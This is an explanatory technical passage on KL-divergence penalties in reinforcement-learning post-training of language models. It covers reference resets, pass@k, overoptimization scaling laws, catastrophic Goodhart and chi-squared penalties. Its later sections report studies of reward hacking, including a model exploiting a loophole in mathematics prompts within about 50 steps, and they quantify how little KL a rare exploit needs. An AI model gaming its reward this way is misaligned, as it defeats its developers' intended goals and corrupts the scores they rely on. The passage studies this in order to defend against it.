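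The effect was smaller in a card game where the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

These results support the view that reinforcement learning preserves more of what a model could already do, but they do not isolate the effect of training on the policy's own samples, because the two methods learned from different signals. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers found necessary to stabilize its output format.

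### Measured distance without a penalty

Few published figures exist for total KL in runs without a penalty. Lambert shows the logged curve from one such run, which trained OLMo-2-7B with GRPO directly from the base model, with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert describes this as a healthy shape.

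In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the next-token probabilities of the base Qwen2.5-32B with those of a version trained with DAPO, which has no reference penalty. They did this at every position in the trained model's responses to competition mathematics problems. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

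In one experiment, the base model wrote solutions, but the next token came from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing 7.8% of the tokens, about 280 per response, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 8% to over 44%, roughly the trained model's own score. Replacing about 10% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's erased the gain. Where the models disagreed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

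These few changes could still add up to a large total KL. The total cannot be calculated from the team's figures, which leave out unlikely tokens and use a measure of divergence that cannot exceed 0.69 at any position.

Other runs without a penalty fail. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 104 billion parameters using a method that strongly amplifies unlikely tokens. Without a KL penalty, the gap between the training and inference engines kept growing, the policy lost its randomness, and the reward crashed. A penalty with β = 0.0001 and a periodically updated reference prevented this. In a later stage of training their trillion-parameter model, they started from a model already fine-tuned on good reasoning and removed the penalty, and training remained stable. Whether a model stays close to where it started without a penalty evidently depends on the algorithm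 and the starting model.

The evidence on forgetting also comes from short runs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models with reinforcement learning for one pass through the data, and Chen, Razin and colleagues trained theirs for two. A weak pull toward the starting model could be enough to keep a model close to it in runs this short but not over thousands of updates.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

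If reinforcement learning only reweights what a model already writes, it may be unable to teach anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 0.26 and its average pass@256 is 0.96. If training changes the success rates to 90% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to 0.45 and average pass@256 falls to 0.61.

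Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and argued that the base model sets an upper bound on the trained model's reasoning ability. The base model could already sample the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of solvable problems often shrank during training. Results were similar across six popular algorithms, but learning from a stronger teacher's answers could add new ways of reasoning.

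*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can do.

Overall scores can hide gains on some problems behind losses on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty and tracked individual problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A larger number later became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

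They blame continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already practically 1, so more training on that problem cannot raise it but can still make the policy less varied. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because those attempts included no correct answers to imitate, the updates worked only by making the sampled wrong answers less likely.

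A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On two other hard benchmarks, the method matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points.

Failing 256 times also does not show that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The base model may therefore already have been able to solve some of the problems that seem newly solvable.

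Other work from 2026 suggests that both sides are partly right. Tang and colleagues describe an early "discovery" phase in their trillion-parameter model, when the range of problems it could solve grew, followed by a long "sharpening" phase within that range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a little guidance from a teacher on problems near the limit of the model's ability. Some attempts then succeed and can be reinforced, and pass@256 improves more consistently than with ordinary training. The new reasoning here comes partly from the teacher. NVIDIA's ProRL also reports that much longer training with a penalty expanded the model's abilities.

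A base model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning can improve it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two checkpoints of the open model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. One reached 8.5% in its best run, and the other reached 55%. Even random rewards produced large gains for some later checkpoints. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the ability must have come largely from earlier training.

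Neither side's results show how far a model has moved, since even a large gain in success rate can require a KL divergence of only a few nats, and a loss of variety can require even less. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" solutions with little reverse KL if the reference model already produces them, so the paper also tracks forward KL.

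## Whether anchoring lasts through long training runs

Over thousands of updates, a KL penalty with a fixed reference model starts to hold back the policy's improvement, because the penalty applies to the whole distance the policy has moved since the start. Some developers who keep a penalty in long runs therefore replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, a step called a reference reset. Resets let training continue, but they remove the limit on how far the policy can move from the original model.

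### Why updates shrink under a fixed reference

Take a prompt with one right answer, which earns a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, which earns 0. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering correctly, and let $L$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the right answer above the reference's. The gradient of the penalized objective with respect to those log-odds is

$$p(1-p)\,(1-\beta L).$$

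The reward contributes the 1 in the second factor and the penalty contributes $-\beta L$. With β = 0.1, updates on this prompt are half as large as they would be without the penalty once the log-odds have risen by 5. They stop once the log-odds have risen by 10, because the policy has then reached its target distribution.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a more severe form of this conflict in robotics. Their reference policy was a neural network trained to imitate an expert, and it predicted each action as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In situations far from the demonstrations, $\sigma_0$ collapsed toward zero, so the network's predictions were most confident where it had the least data. The gradient of the penalty grows as $1/\sigma_0^2$. If $\sigma_0$ falls from 0.1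 to 0.01, an action that misses the reference's mean by 0.1 adds 50 nats to the divergence instead of 0.5. Learning became slow and unstable, and using a reference whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations fixed the problem. A reference language model could cause similar trouble if it is confidently wrong about text unlike its training data, and a policy may produce more of that text as a run goes on.

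### ProRL

NVIDIA's ProRL recipe combined a small penalty with reference resets. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the company's researchers applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write long chains of reasoning. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001 and DAPO-style clipping. The work took about 16,000 GPU hours.

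Training consisted of eight consecutive runs. The researchers reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule, and each time they also cleared the optimizer's accumulated state. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL divergence spiked. After the first reset, validation scores rose again under otherwise unchanged settings.

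The final model scored higher than the starting model by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The gain on puzzles is partly due to formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags.

These runs do not isolate the effect of moving the reference, because even the first reset also cleared the optimizer, and later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples. NVIDIA's researchers say that the KL term can eventually dominate the loss and slow learning, but by the formula above, a β of 0.0001 would stop learning only after the log-odds had risen by 10,000. The slowdown more likely comes from the k3 estimator, which produces an outsized gradient on tokens that the policy has become very unlikely to produce. This would also fit the spikes in KL.

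### The arithmetic of resets

Suppose each round of training reaches its target distribution exactly, and the result becomes the reference for the next round. Then

$$\pi_m\propto\pi_{m-1}\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{m-2}\,e^{2r/\beta}\propto\cdots\propto\pi_0\,e^{mr/\beta}.$$

The last expression is the target of a single round with coefficient $\beta/m$ and the original model as the reference. After $m$ rounds, the effective penalty is therefore $m$ times weaker than the configured one.

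In the two-answer example, suppose the original model gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e$, or about 2.72.

| Rounds | Chance of the right answer | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) | Equivalent single β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
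| 7 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 2.92 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 6.43 | 0.1 |

No round moves the policy more than about 0.12 nats from its current reference, so a developer who watches only that divergence would think the run was well anchored. Across the rounds, though, the policy has gone from almost never giving this answer to almost always giving it. The same would happen with a wrong answer that the reward scored as correct.

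If the reference is fixed and a policy scores at least as well as the reference after subtracting the KL penalty, the penalty is no larger than the policy's gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's total KL is therefore at most 1/β, which is 1 nat in this example. Resets raise this limit to $m$/β. At ProRL's β, the limit was already around 10,000 nats before the first reset, so resetting the reference removed little practical protection against drift.

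Resetting the reference model also makes mistakes permanent. If a round of training accidentally makes a good answer very unlikely, a penalty toward the original model keeps pulling its probability back up. After a reset, the new reference almost never gives that answer either, so the penalty no longer helps restore it.

### Why many small rounds may work better than one

Resets and a smaller β can have different effects in practice, although they are equivalent by this arithmetic. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, where they prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best response rarer even while the average reward rises. They call this failure coverage collapse.

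A small example shows how this can start. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17, a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.70, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.13. The update changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.034 for the best response and 0.070 for the slightly worse one. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best response's probability falls at first.

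In Huang and colleagues' worst case, the base model writes the best response at least one time in six, yet training needs exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the base model does not prevent this. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty's coefficient β can be no larger than roughly ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the probability of the best response has fallen almost to zero.

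With resets, β can stay large. If every round reaches its target, the shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\beta\ln C/t$, where $C$ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response. With $C=6$ and β = 1, the shortfall is below 0.02 after a hundred rounds, and no single round has to move the policy far. The guarantees for complete algorithms assume a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features, and a reward linear in those features. They make the benefit of resets plausible but do not show how often coverage collapse affects real runs.

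Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested this formula by training Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds to choose the next step in two simple tasks. The tasks had only 8 and 12 possible states, so they could measure the model's choice probabilities by repeated sampling. They refreshed the reference between rounds and set β to 0.375, so the equivalent β after eight rounds should have been 0.375/8, or about 0.047. The measured values were about 0.14 and 0.16, so the policy had moved only about a third as far as the formula implies. With β at 1.5 or more, the formula was nearly exact. Song and Zhu attribute the gap at lower values to rounds that ended before the policy reached its target.

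*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared resets with a weaker penalty on summarizing Reddit posts and also found different results. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, no fixed β matched the result with resets. A separate, stronger reward model preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. Two of the other three models also improved with resets, and the fourth did about as well either way. On the more general AlpacaFarm instructions, however, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. Resets evidently don't reliably improve on a well-tuned penalty when training uses a learned reward.

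### Thousands of steps with and without a penalty

ProRL's successor, ProRL v2, continued training the same model to about 3,000 steps and kept the resets. Progress then nearly stopped. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained the model for 535 more steps with the same recipe, and the mathematics score rose only from 61.7 to 62.0 and the logic-puzzle score from 61.3 to 61.5. Both had been slightly higher during those steps. Raising the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 512 restarted the gains, and the scores reached 63.0 and 63.1 after 191 steps. These differences are small, but they suggest that at this stage too few samples held the policy back more than its anchor did.

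A much simpler recipe reached a similar level with no KL penalty and no resets. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps using GRPO with fixed settings and a raised upper clip. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.1% for ProRL v2, after training on about half as many tokens. The randomness of its outputs stayed in a steady range throughout. The recipe also worked on a second model for 3,440 steps.

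*JustRL* shows that a long run can be stable without a KL penalty, but He and colleagues did not measure how far the model moved from its starting point. They also trained only on mathematics, while ProRL covered five domains. The penalty may have been unnecessary because they raised the clipping limit. In NVIDIA's own tests, the model's outputs quickly lost their randomness under plain GRPO without a penalty, and either raising the clipping limit or adding a small penalty slowed this decline.

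Other long runs needed extra measures to keep performance from falling. Tang and colleagues, whose large base model failed without a penalty, also had a run collapse within about 800 steps, which they fixed by correcting the mismatch between the training and inference engines. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually shifts a model's reasoning into another language during training. It reports that performance drops substantially when training omits both the penalty and the reset late in the run. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

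The quality of the reward also affects how long training stays stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training in successive stages, recommends a penalty toward a frozen reference when RLHF collapses early. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a set of stabilizing techniques extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without those techniques, and the results were as good or slightly better.

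### Other ways to place the anchor

Holding the total KL at a fixed target is the most direct way to limit the policy's distance from the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues' controller did this by raising or lowering β after each batch. However, extra training then cannot move the policy further away. Once the policy reaches the highest reward available at that KL, it can improve further only if developers raise the target.

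An adaptive β can also have bounds. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) sets a target KL of 0.03 and keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the measured KL is more than 20% above the target and divides it by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below. Ziegler and colleagues' controller would need about 20 batches to change β that much. But if the policy keeps drifting after β reaches 0.15, the 2026 scheme no longer enforces the target.

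A moving-average reference follows the policy gradually instead of jumping. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update its parameters by

$$\theta_{\text{ema}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

If the policy's parameters move at a steady rate, the reference settles $1/(1-\eta)$ updates behind them. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with one reference update every 10 training steps, which puts the reference about 1,000 steps behind. It therefore restrains fast changes but not slow drift, and it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model.

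The pull toward the reference can also be too strong, in which case the policy can overshoot the reference and start to oscillate. Zhang and Ba show that the gap between the two stays stable only if $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$, where α is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the model's outputs respond to its most sensitive combination of parameters.

For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with the moving average raised the average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise estimate of the KL raised it further, to about 42%. Zhang and Ba also found that training all of a model's parameters collapsed unless β was above zero.

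Post-training in several stages acts like resetting the reference if each stage uses its starting checkpoint as the reference, except that the reward changes between stages. If three stages use rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ with the same β, the final target is the original model reweighted by $\exp((r_1+r_2+r_3)/\beta)$. Each stage's penalty helps preserve what the model learned in earlier stages, including mistakes, but none of the penalties measures the distance from the base model.

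### Agents with many turns

Per-token divergences add up to a much larger total over an agent's episode than over a single response. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 500 tokens in each of 64 turns has a total KL of 320 nats. The text that tools return adds nothing, because its probability given the call is the same whichever model made the call, so it cancels in the ratio.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) adds up the log-ratio between the trained and base models' probabilities over whole episodes. The total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful episodes and 26 for the base model's. In natural logarithms, 228 means that an episode is about $10^{99}$ times as likely under the trained model, even though the base model assigns the individual actions about as much probability as it assigns its own. A model that always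 succeeds can be as little as a few nats from the base model, so most of this movement was probably not needed to earn the reward.

A penalty on the total KL would subtract 0.23 from such an episode's reward at β = 0.001 and 9.1 at β = 0.04, when success typically earns a reward of 1, so developers would have to lower β as episodes lengthen. A fixed target for the total KL has a similar problem, since 10 nats spread over 32,000 tokens is only 0.0003 nats per token. The policy could also use all 10 nats on a few decisive actions and stay close to the reference everywhere else. Averaging the penalty over tokens, as GRPO does, avoids both problems but doesn't limit the total KL.

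Zhang and Ba recommend the per-token penalty for long reasoning and agent tasks. In their search experiment, WARP, which penalizes the whole sequence, scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. Because the experiment compared two complete methods, the form of the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Shah and colleagues found the opposite on single responses to mathematics problems, where a penalty in the reward did better than GRPO's token-level loss. The best choice may depend on episode length, but neither experiment varied it.

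Recipes for agents accordingly differ in whether they penalize distance from the original model. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the penalty over whole episodes but sets β to zero, as TMax did. *KLong* (2026), which gradually raises the time limit on very long tasks, uses the model from the previous training iteration as its reference. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) keeps the base model as the reference throughout, on the grounds that repeated training on the same tasks narrows the policy, while recipes that dropped the penalty could rely on a steady supply of fresh problems.

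## What a KL limit can do when the reward is wrong

A limit on total KL also limits how common any one behavior can become, whatever the reward favors. Take any set of responses, such as those that exploit a flaw in a test, and call it an event. If the event has probability $p$ under the reference and $q$ under the policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

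The right side is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, and the inequality holds because merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. The two sides are equal if the policy changes only how often the event happens.

Making an event certain requires a KL divergence of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the event's probability under the reference model. So 10 nats are enough for an event that the reference produces once in 22,026 responses, and 20 nats for one it produces about once in 485 million. Occasional misbehavior requires far less. A policy needs only 0.08 nats to do something once in every hundred responses that the reference does once in a million.

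A tight cap on KL still gives a guarantee. Under a cap of 1 nat, an event that occurs in one in a million of the reference model's responses can occur in at most 9.5% of the trained model's. But a long response can use up 100 nats through slight drift at every token, which is enough to make an event of one in $10^{43}$ certain. A penalty in the reward sets no cap and instead subtracts β times the KL. Always producing the one-in-a-million event lowers the reward by 0.55 at β = 0.04 and by 0.014 at β = 0.001, so at the lower value almost any exploit gains more reward than the penalty removes.

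### Overoptimization curves

The bound does not show how quickly a policy goes wrong in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which avoided paying for human judgments at every step. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

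They used two methods. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and has a KL of about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL of the peak for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The first formula passed a fair test. The researchers chose it from data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores at 10.

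Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so policies could be optimized further against them before the true reward fell. Policy size hardly mattered, and the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same point, both as the true reward rose and as it fell. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too loose for another.

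The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not change the gold score at that KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL on the same curve of gold score against KL, so it affected the gold score much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, the penalty is still useful to a developer who can't measure the true score and so doesn't know when to stop, but the developer then has to guess β.

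### What later measurements changed

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The win rates still declined after correction for response length.

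Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2fM)\}},$$

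where $f$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Past the point where the two terms are equal, more KL cannot buy more true reward. Doubling the data moves that point by at most 0.69 nats.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain did grow extremely slowly with data. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the exact square root is weaker than that for logarithmic growth. They used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of sampled responses rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

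### The exact frontier

For a correct reward, the most that any policy can gain at a given KL has an exact formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive it from the target distribution, for which $r=\beta\ln(p_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$. Averaging this once over the target and once over the reference, then subtracting, gives

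$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|p_\beta)\big].$$

In the earlier example with three completions and β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats. Half their sum is 0.35, which is exactly the rise in the chance of reward from 0.10 to 0.45. The square-root law derived earlier still holds approximately for small KL, because the two divergences are nearly equal close to the reference and the formula then reduces to that law. The paper nevertheless presents the formula as disproving it.

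The frontier can be estimated from the reference model's samples before any training. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-$n$ came close to the frontier at every KL, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search over settings. Much of the KL from reinforcement learning evidently does not raise the reward, which fits the slower curves that Gao and colleagues found.

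These experiments scored policies with the same reward they optimized, so they did not test reward hacking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a theorem about it. When the proxy overrates a response by an error $e$, the target gives that response $\exp(e/\beta)$ times the weight it would have under the correct reward. For an error of 0.5, this factor is 148 at β = 0.1 and 22,026 at β = 0.05. They also prove that averaging $n$ reward models shrinks the resulting loss in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but only if the models' errors cancel on average. Averaging would not remove flaws that all the reward models share.

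### Catastrophic Goodhart

Whether a KL limit can contain the effects of errors in the reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true value plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now scores above $t$. If the original probability of exceeding $t$ was $p_t$, the cost is roughly

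$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, $-\ln p_t$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The table compares a heavy tail ($p_t=t^{-3}$) with a light tail ($p_t=e^{-t}$) for $c=10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
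| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference in all but one response in 100,000, yet its average reward is at least 10 higher. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot have much higher true value. Reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL goes to zero and true value stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

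If the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the target policy's weight $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ splits into a factor for value and a factor for error, so lowering β always raises average true value. If value and error are both normal with the same spread, half the KL comes from raising the value and half from raising the error.

The weak assumption is that the error is independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is zero for responses of unusually high or low value, and normal with a larger standard deviation for middling ones. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, but selecting for very high reward still selects middling responses, since only they can have a large error. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues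 saw true scores fall.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models' rewards for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked light-tailed. For random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's rewards also looked light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for the strings with the highest Starling rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence.

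The theorem proves that policies with a small KL penalty and no real benefit exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Bounded rewards, such as the zero-or-one rewards of most automatic checks, rule out the extreme case but not an ordinary exploit, whose KL penalty is still only $-\beta\ln p$.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence charges much more for rare behavior:

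$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. If a policy makes a one-in-22,026 event certain, its chi-squared divergence is 22,025, while its KL is 10. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the reference. A cap on chi-squared therefore limits how far a policy can exploit any error with finite variance, including most heavy-tailed ones. For the heavy tail in the table, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million as the KL approaches zero.

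Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add the chi-squared term to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This is a one-line code change. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL target can make a response up to 22,026 times as likely as it is under the reference, and adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to roughly 11 times. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. Standard DPO has no such guarantee, because its errors can depend on the worst-covered policy available.

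The same strict limit would also hold back improvement when the reward is right. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a cap of about 11 times the reference probability keeps the success rate near 1%, while the KL target at the same β succeeds 96% of the time. Chi-squared penalties are therefore better suited to a reward model that may be wrong than to a reliable checker.

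### Penalties on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the chi-squared limit into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $c$ over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1c\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

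With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain.

The divergence here compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action in it. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step makes choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average difference in choices stays small despite this change. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot writing one response, but they differ for agents whose actions change their surroundings.

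Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. Higher true reward is better, and each figure uses the best penalty strength they found.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
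| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |

The largest difference is between having a penalty and having none. In RLHF, performance collapsed without a penalty and improved slightly with the ordinary KL penalty. Chi-squared added only 0.13 more, which is within the variation between runs. The benefit of the KL penalty doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping the unpenalized run early might have done as well. In the other four settings, chi-squared on states and actions beat both penalties on actions alone. KL on states and actions reached −48.9 in glucose control, so nearly all of the gain there came from penalizing visited states. In the tomato-watering game it reached only 6.86, so most of the gain there also required chi-squared.

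Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers normally don't know. Chi-squared penalties did well over a wider range of strengths, so they are easier to set without it. Penalizing visited states also requires training a second network alongside the policy to distinguish its behavior from the base policy's.

### Trusted directions in weight space

Another approach constrains the weights instead of the outputs. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning and a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy exploited the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass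 through the data.

They noticed that the main direction of change in the weights stayed fairly steady in clean runs but shifted away in runs with reward hacking. To prevent hacking, they first train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and extract the main directions in which those steps moved each weight matrix. They then project every later reinforcement learning gradient onto those directions. With one, five or ten directions, true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. Two methods that smooth the training, one from Ackermann and colleagues, only delayed the collapse.

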